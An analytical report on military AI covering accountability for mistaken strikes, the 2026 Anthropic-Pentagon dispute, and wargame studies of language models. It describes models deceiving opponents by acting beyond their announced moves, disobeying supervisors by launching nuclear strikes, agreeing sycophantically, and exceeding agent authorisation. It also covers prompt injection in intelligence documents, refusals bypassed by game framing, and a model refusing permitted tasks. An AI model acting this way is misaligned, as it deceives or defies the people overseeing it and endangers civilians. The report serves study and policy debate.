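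### Did AI create the gap? The Kunduz hospital

An earlier American attack suggests that this pattern of blame is not new. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces days before. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early and never received the list. They were looking for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. Their coordinates were for an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match a spoken description. Just before firing, they sent the building's position to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the position matched the hospital's.

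The US military published its findings in April 2016. Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but that none had committed a war crime because none knew that the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands or removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. The government offered condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed.

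No learning software chose the target in Kunduz. As at Minab, the correct information existed within the US military but did not reach the people who needed it, and guilt was divided among so many people that prosecutors had no case. AI did not create this problem. The philosopher Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" in 1980, when writing about civil servants.

Software could still make it harder to establish responsibility. An officer who believes that the system has checked the data can more plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake than one who knows that nobody has checked it. Software also involves a contractor, which has its own legal protection. And a faster process produces more strikes, each of which may involve a small, excusable error. But a computer can keep a far more complete account of what happened than a gunship crew can give from memory. If the Pentagon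 kept such records and opened them to investigators, software might make responsibility easier to establish than it was in Kunduz.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers use "responsibility gap" for a more radical problem. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. He argued that we hold people responsible for what they can control, and that control requires some ability to predict what a machine will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there would be nobody else to blame.

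Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes make its own choices, so blaming them seems unfair. The commander who sent it did not order the attack and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

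His argument assumes a machine that makes its own choices to a degree no current weapon has reached. It does not fit the Minab strike, where people wrote the wrong label and others could have corrected it. It fits more closely a system like Lavender, if its developers could not explain why it gave a man a high score, or a drone that misidentifies a class of object in a way nobody tested for.

The usual reply is that people always choose to deploy the machine. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a place where it cannot tell civilians from fighters is responsible for what follows. Unpredictability is no excuse if the commander knew about it, just as it is no excuse for someone who lets a dangerous dog loose.

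This reply handles the moral part of the argument fairly well, but the criminal law less well. Suppose an official approves a drone that misidentified one target in 500 during careful trials, knowing that it will probably kill some civilians. If the drone then destroys a clinic and kills its patients, the official took a considered risk that the law may well allow, and the operator used an approved weapon as the manual instructed. Someone was responsible for the choice, but nobody committed a crime. The number of such cases depends on how reliable the systems are and how carefully commanders restrict them.

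### Liability without fault

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation. Many countries make people who carry on very dangerous activities pay for the damage even if they were careful, and Crootof applied the same principle to states. In 2022 she extended the proposal to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

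A rule requiring states to pay for every mistake would have simplified the Minab case. The families would need to show only that an American missile killed their relatives, which investigators have done from videos, fragments and lists of names. Nobody would have to prove what an officer knew or obtain the findings of a secret inquiry. The rule would also give states some reason to prevent mistakes.

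The strength of that reason would depend on the amount paid for each death. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000, payments for 156 deaths would total $936,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. At the Flight 655 average of about $249,000 a person, they would total about $39 million. That is a tiny part of the cost of a war, though a government might worry more about the publicity of a claim than about the money.

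The main objection is practical, because states would have to agree to the rule and those that fight most often would pay most. An enemy that hides among civilians might also gain if the other side had to pay for each death the enemy provoked. Compensation can also look like a fee for permission to kill. Crootof intends her scheme to add to criminal law rather than replace it, but a government could well prefer paying to prosecuting. Her proposal is still the most promising answer to cases in which everyone acted reasonably, because in those cases there is no guilty person for further investigation to find.

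### Why records matter

The result of every other route depends on evidence that the military controls. Whether an officer at Minab was honestly mistaken or reckless may depend on whether the officer's screen showed a warning about old data. Palantir's responsibility depends partly on what Maven displayed and what the company had told its users. Investigators could answer both questions within minutes if they had a log that recorded the software version, the sources behind each recommendation and their dates, any warnings, what the reviewer opened and for how long, and who gave approval.

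The US military may not always have kept such records. In February 2024 a Centcom official, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for a wave of more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon has since reportedly said it could not tell whether AI was used in strikes in Iraq that year. If that is accurate, investigators could not establish whether software contributed to a particular death, let alone whether someone relied on it unreasonably.

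A log would attract spies, and officers might be less candid when checking a target if they expected lawyers to study every click. But banks and airlines keep similar records of decisions that matter less, and the military could keep its logs secret and let cleared investigators read them. Good records would also protect an officer who had made every reasonable check. They would help the families at Minab only if someone outside the chain of command could see them, since the Pentagon has so far withheld even the inquiry it has already carried out.

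## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

A company that supplies software to the armed forces can try to prevent some uses by writing limits into its contract. Anthropic's terms ruled out using its language model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the government barred Claude from military work.

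### The demand for "any lawful use"

The military first used Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In June and July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, instead of a higher one written for AI.

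Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the two uses had never been part of the company's contracts. The Pentagon had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. A government could hold both views if it needed a product but distrusted its maker. It would then have to justify the distrust, which became the main issue in court.

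The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. Hegseth implied that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. But *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the Pentagon had replaced it. By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign there.

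### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that the authority to set rules for using force belongs to the president and Congress, who are elected, rather than to Anthropic's unelected managers. The maker of a Tomahawk missile does not choose which targets the Navy may attack, and on this view the maker of a language model has no better claim to do so.

A limit built into software can also block a permitted request in an emergency. For example, an officer under missile attack might ask for help assigning interceptors, and a filter might mistake the request for a forbidden one. The officer would have no time to call the supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a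 supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The two sides describe the limits differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also excluded "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's use in the Maven Smart System, or with Amodei's statement that the military used Claude for operational planning. But Claude reportedly refused some tasks the government wanted done, a problem Anthropic later fixed, so the model may have been more restrictive in practice than the contract.

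Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objects that today's leading models are too unreliable to run them. He says the Pentagon turned down an offer of joint research to improve them.

On surveillance, he argues that the law has fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Such records identify people easily. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of 1.5 million phone users. Until now, the labour of combining such data has protected most people. If one profile takes an analyst a day, 1,000 analysts can compile about 250,000 a year, whereas software could cover the whole population.

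The Pentagon's appeal to the law is weakest where few laws apply. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a July letter to Hegseth that no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them, Directive 3000.09. For these weapons, "any lawful use" therefore leaves most of the decision to the department that wants to use them.

Anthropic's limits are a poor substitute for legislation, though. Anthropic can drop them when it needs the money, and they apply only to its own products. They would also have affected few existing weapons, since drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia use small image-recognition networks, which other suppliers can provide.

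### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI keeps some technical control. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as a drone's), and OpenAI operates the safety filters and can update them.

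The cloud rule makes it hard to use the model inside a weapon that must work without a radio link, but it doesn't stop officers at headquarters from using the model to propose targets.

OpenAI also claims that its contract locks in today's law on autonomous weapons. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that this is probably wrong. If it is wrong, a use that later becomes lawful would also become permissible under the contract.

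On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. They were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Two months later Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms. She asked whether it had offered any of these companies wording that it had denied to Anthropic. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies gave up limits like Anthropic's or kept some of them in a different form.

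### Two designations, two courts

The government had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue twice.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
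| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin said in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The judges in Washington viewed the urgency differently, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

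In her final ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin went further than in her first and called the government's record "slim". Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. An internal Pentagon memorandum had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also found no back door that would let Anthropic reach Claude once it was running in a national security system. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

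The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

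Both rulings can stand, because they concern different laws and the appeals judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But their reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI also trains its own models, and its published terms let it update the filters that determine what the models refuse. The Pentagon can reply that OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and is less likely to use that power against it, but this is a judgement about trust, since the two companies have much the same technical power.

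MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief by seventeen former national security officials from both parties. The officials argued that companies will build fewer safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban. They also noted that Hegseth announced the designation four days before making the formal determination that was supposed to justify it.

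On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law written for hostile foreign actors (Adevărul, a Romanian newspaper, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request still appeared to be pending in early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

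### How language models fail in military work

Several weaknesses of language models are relevant to whether Amodei is right about reliability, although neither case depended on that question. These weaknesses also matter for the intelligence and planning work that Anthropic was willing to support.

A language model writes by predicting likely words, so it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that developers encourage this by scoring models on the number of right answers, which rewards guessing. In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its o4-mini model almost never declined to answer on a test of short factual questions, and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A newer model declined about half the questions, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. An intelligence officer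 would be much safer with the newer model, even though o4-mini would rank higher on right answers alone.

Those questions were hard, and the models had no documents to consult, so a summary of ten intelligence reports should contain far fewer errors. It might still name a unit that none of the reports mentions. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that a partly invented assessment could lead to a target recommendation that someone approves in seconds, though she cites no case of this. Anyone who reads the original reports can spot an invented detail, which was not true of the outdated record behind the Minab strike, but people use summaries to avoid reading the reports.

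Models also tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on ratings from people who like being agreed with. For *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues put mathematical and medical questions to three models and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers to agree in about 58 per cent of cases. Often this corrected a mistake, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the new answer was wrong. An officer who asks for evidence that a compound is still a naval headquarters may therefore get only supporting evidence, when a neutral question would have turned up the playground there.

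Hidden instructions are a particular danger in intelligence work, which involves reading what the enemy has written. A model receives its user's request and the documents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. An enemy could add a line to a web page or a captured file telling the model to leave a certain bridge out of its summary. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million such attempts against 22 AI agents, which are programs that let a model take actions with other software. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3 per cent, made an agent break its rules. Even a low success rate is a risk, because an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

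IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* repeats a WIRED report that a contractor connected a personal coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website known to be vulnerable to injected instructions. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the vulnerability, and Accenture says an independent investigation found no merit in the allegations.

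An update can also change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. It later said that the results of its standard tests had looked good and that none of the tests it used to approve releases measured this tendency, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

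Hegseth's strategy makes such surprises more likely, because it requires the newest models to be available to troops within 30 days of public release. At ten careful trials a day, testers could run 300 in that time, which would show at most that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. Automated tests are much faster, but somebody has to know the right answers, and an expert needs hours to judge a summary of a hundred intelligence reports. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

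In 2026 AI companies' own agents also went beyond what they were authorised to do. Pentagon staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May of that year, and the companies' experience is a good reason to restrict military agents' access by technical means instead of relying on instructions to stay within bounds. It is not evidence that military agents have exceeded their authorisation, or that a model with no access to other software could.

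The 2025 tests used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may do better. The tests also did not cover versions adapted for military use. Still, the results support Amodei's refusal to let a language model choose targets by itself. They do not rule out that a model could eventually do so safely, and Amodei does not claim otherwise.

### Replacing Claude

Michael conceded in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, more than six months after the ban. Michael expected to finish the move that month, according to the same report. The Maven work had moved months earlier.

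Replacing a model inside a working system takes a lot of work. Security staff have to authorise the new model for classified networks. Engineers then have to rewrite its instructions, because wording that suits one model may work badly with another, and check that other programs can still read its output. If Claude always wrote latitude before longitude and its successor sometimes reversed them, a point near Minab would become one in Latvia. A program would probably reject that, but it might miss a changed date format or a dropped "possibly". Testers should therefore run both models on the same past cases and compare the results. Users also have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make.

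Michael says the change has "been great", and that Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT and find xAI's Grok much faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither users' preferences nor speed measures accuracy. Hegseth's strategy addresses part of the problem by requiring AI systems to have standard connections so that another company can replace a component.

Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon if one of them withdraws, raises its prices or falls behind. But it has fewer leading models to choose from than that number suggests, because several of the eight mainly provide chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by July. Using a second model to check the first is also less reliable than it appears. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models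 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

The ban also hurts the Pentagon if Anthropic has a model that is hard to get elsewhere. Officials continued to discuss using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and repairing weaknesses in software, after declaring the company a risk. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said only that it did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the tasks that Anthropic refuses.

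## Language models in simulated international crises

By replacing Claude with other language models, the Pentagon may have changed the advice its officers would get in a crisis. Researchers have run simulations in which models from several companies led imaginary countries, and the models behaved very differently under the same rules. Many of them threatened or used nuclear weapons, though the rules of some simulations rewarded them for it.

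### How the experiments work

A researcher gives a model a role, such as the leader of a country, and a background text about the country's aims, forces and rivals. The model chooses from a list of permitted actions, from talks to nuclear attack. In a simulation with several turns, software works out the consequences and adds them to the text for the next turn. Researchers repeat each simulation because a model's answers vary by chance, and they often use a score to compare the results.

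*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used eight countries named after colours. Each action earned points for escalation: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack.

Suppose Red learns that Purple has acquired nuclear weapons. The model playing Red sends Blue a message, builds up its forces and launches a nuclear attack on Purple. If the message counts as status quo (0 points) and the build-up as posturing (4), the nuclear attack (60) brings Red's score to 64. If the other seven countries score nothing, the average for the day is 8. A second model then writes a summary of the consequences, which all eight countries receive before they choose again. In one of the real games, GPT-3.5 made a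 similar choice while playing Red, after writing that it would "neutralize their nuclear threat".

### Eight countries, five models

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The team ran ten games with each model from each of three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

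Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. The simulated countries kept arming, although disarmament would have improved their political stability. Escalation scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers could not predict these jumps.

Nuclear attacks were rare in most of the games. In games that began calmly, GPT-3.5 launched about 1.2 per game, or 0.2 per cent of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any starting scenario, but GPT-4-Base launched about 20 per game and once explained an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that safety training matters a great deal, though the base model was also worse at following instructions.

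The average escalation score can be misleading. In the scenario with a calm start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without committing any violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite occasionally launching nuclear attacks. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and because the score adds up all actions, many small provocations can outweigh one catastrophic act.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar experiment from 2025 with 12 newer models. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger.

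### A comparison with 214 experts

To judge whether a model is unusually aggressive, researchers need to know what people would do in the same game. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed some of the Chinese militia, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games with the same material, writing out the discussion of an imagined six-person team.

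For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. With 48 teams, the margin of error for an action that half of them choose is about 14 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

Among the clearer differences, all three models were more likely than the experts to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Of the human teams that chose calming actions in the first move, 65 per cent chose aggressive ones in the second. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models, with wide margins of error.

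The models were poor at imitating people. Members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what a team did. A planner using one of these models to predict how a cautious rival and a reckless one would act might well have got the same answer for both.

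Instructions meant to restrain a model could also make it more aggressive. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer game where they could deceive each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

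On each turn a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do and then privately chooses an action, which may differ from the one it announced. Both sides act at the same time, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A numerical scale that the models cannot see puts a nuclear strike on a military target at 450, a threat to destroy major cities at 850 and all-out war at 1,000. Any action at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model intended, and only the side responsible learns that this was an accident.

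Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. The percentages below are shares of those 14 sides, but the wins include only those against other models.

| Model | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Reached all-out war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
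| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached 450 on the scale in 95 per cent of the games, and 850 in 76 per cent. Payne describes the 95 per cent figure as tactical nuclear use, but it may be too high. The scale ranks a threat against cities above a strike on troops, so a side that only made threats could count as having used a nuclear weapon.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text by saying that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

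Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

### Deception and deadlines

Gemini's actions matched its announcements half the time, and the other two models' actions did so about three-quarters of the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

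Part of the pattern may come from how he measures honesty. He counts an action as matching an announcement if the two are within 50 points. A formal protest is worth 3 points and a border incursion 50, so a model that announced a protest and then carried out an incursion would count as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as deception. But some of the gaps were far too large for this to explain. In one game Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and then threatened major cities instead.

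GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it was cautious, reached 450 on only one of the six sides it played, and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and usually won. In one of these, a contest over mineral deposits, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won.

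Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Several of the scenarios with deadlines also had much higher stakes. In one, the models were told that defeat would destroy the country's political system, so "all options must be considered". In another, they were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini acted on that briefing and started an all-out war on turn 4. In another game with the same briefing, Claude wrote that the intelligence had significant gaps, began by pulling its forces back, and eventually won. Isolating the effect of time pressure would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

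### One model, three very different results

Two studies published in August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five courses to a named country: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The team asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

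The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time, and was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models make a single decision at the end of a board game. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, in a contest with Beta over a resource. Launching always wins the game for Alpha, and Beta cannot retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of the game, even when Alpha was certain to win without launching.

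GPT-5.2 therefore recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9 per cent of answers in one study and in nearly all answers in another, while in Payne's games it never deliberately chose all-out war. None of these figures alone is a reliable measure of the model's tendency to use nuclear weapons. Much of the difference probably comes from the games, because Touchent's game has a winning move and the benchmark's scenarios have no winner.

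The figures also measure different things, because Payne's are shares of whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games. That is far below the 64 to 86 per cent in Payne's table, so the number of turns explains only part of the gap.

Small changes in wording can affect the results as much as the choice of game. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while the rate was 37 per cent with an instruction to reason in Japanese instead. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, but could not inspect the training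 data to check. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language.

Models often answer the same question differently when it is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, reordering the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions. The answers also varied with the country being advised, and seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype or sound strategic reasoning, and the study was not designed to distinguish between them.

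### From a game to a real crisis

Some of the aggression comes from the rules. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides, and a large enough lead wins. A concession only widens the gap, so a player trying to win had little reason to make one, though Payne calls the complete absence of concessions "somewhat alarming". The conditions for victory also do not count dead civilians, so GPT-5.2 was playing the game well when it used a nuclear weapon to win the mineral deposits.

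However, rewards cannot explain everything, because the countries in Rivera and colleagues' games kept arming even though disarmament had benefits. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from a scholarly literature that covers escalation far more than de-escalation, but nobody has tested this.

Models may also be treating these scenarios as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A high launch rate in the game is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would advise in a plainly serious situation. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but a world of countries called Red and Purple still reads like a game. This is only partly reassuring, because armed forces regularly hold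 exercises, and an officer could get past a refusal by describing a real plan as an exercise, perhaps without meaning to.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence. Of the studies described here, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues had experts play the same game as the models. Payne compares his models with the record since 1945, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers. But leaders in a real crisis could lose their own cities. Experts playing a game face no such risk, and they might also launch if a launch won the game without a penalty. Experts would have to play Payne's game under the same rules to show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

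Language models have played presidents in experiments, but no state is known to have let one decide whether to go to war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Advice that shapes the options

A more realistic danger is that a model influences which options a commander sees. Military planners usually draw up several courses of action for a commander to compare, and a language model can write a first draft in seconds. The commander still decides, but if the draft lists a blockade, an air strike and a nuclear threat, and nobody adds a private offer for both sides to pull back, the commander may never consider one. A model could also improve the list by including an option that a tired staff had missed.

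Chance alone could change which options a model lists. Suppose a model proposes a nuclear threat in one run out of five for a certain crisis. An officer who asks once will probably not see that option, while one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Both may think they have the model's considered advice, and their commanders could start from quite different lists.

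Another problem is that officers in an emergency would naturally mention deadlines and threats to the nation's survival, and GPT-5.2 became aggressive in scenarios with similar wording. In the benchmark, adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models recommend nuclear options more often. An officer who types "we have twelve hours" simply to state a fact may not realise that it could change the advice.

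Staff can reduce these risks with little effort by writing down their own options before reading the model's, asking the same question several times, and removing the deadline to see whether the answer changes. Jensen and colleagues recommend that testers repeat questions, shuffle the options, change the country, and check whether the list leaves out answers the model would otherwise give.

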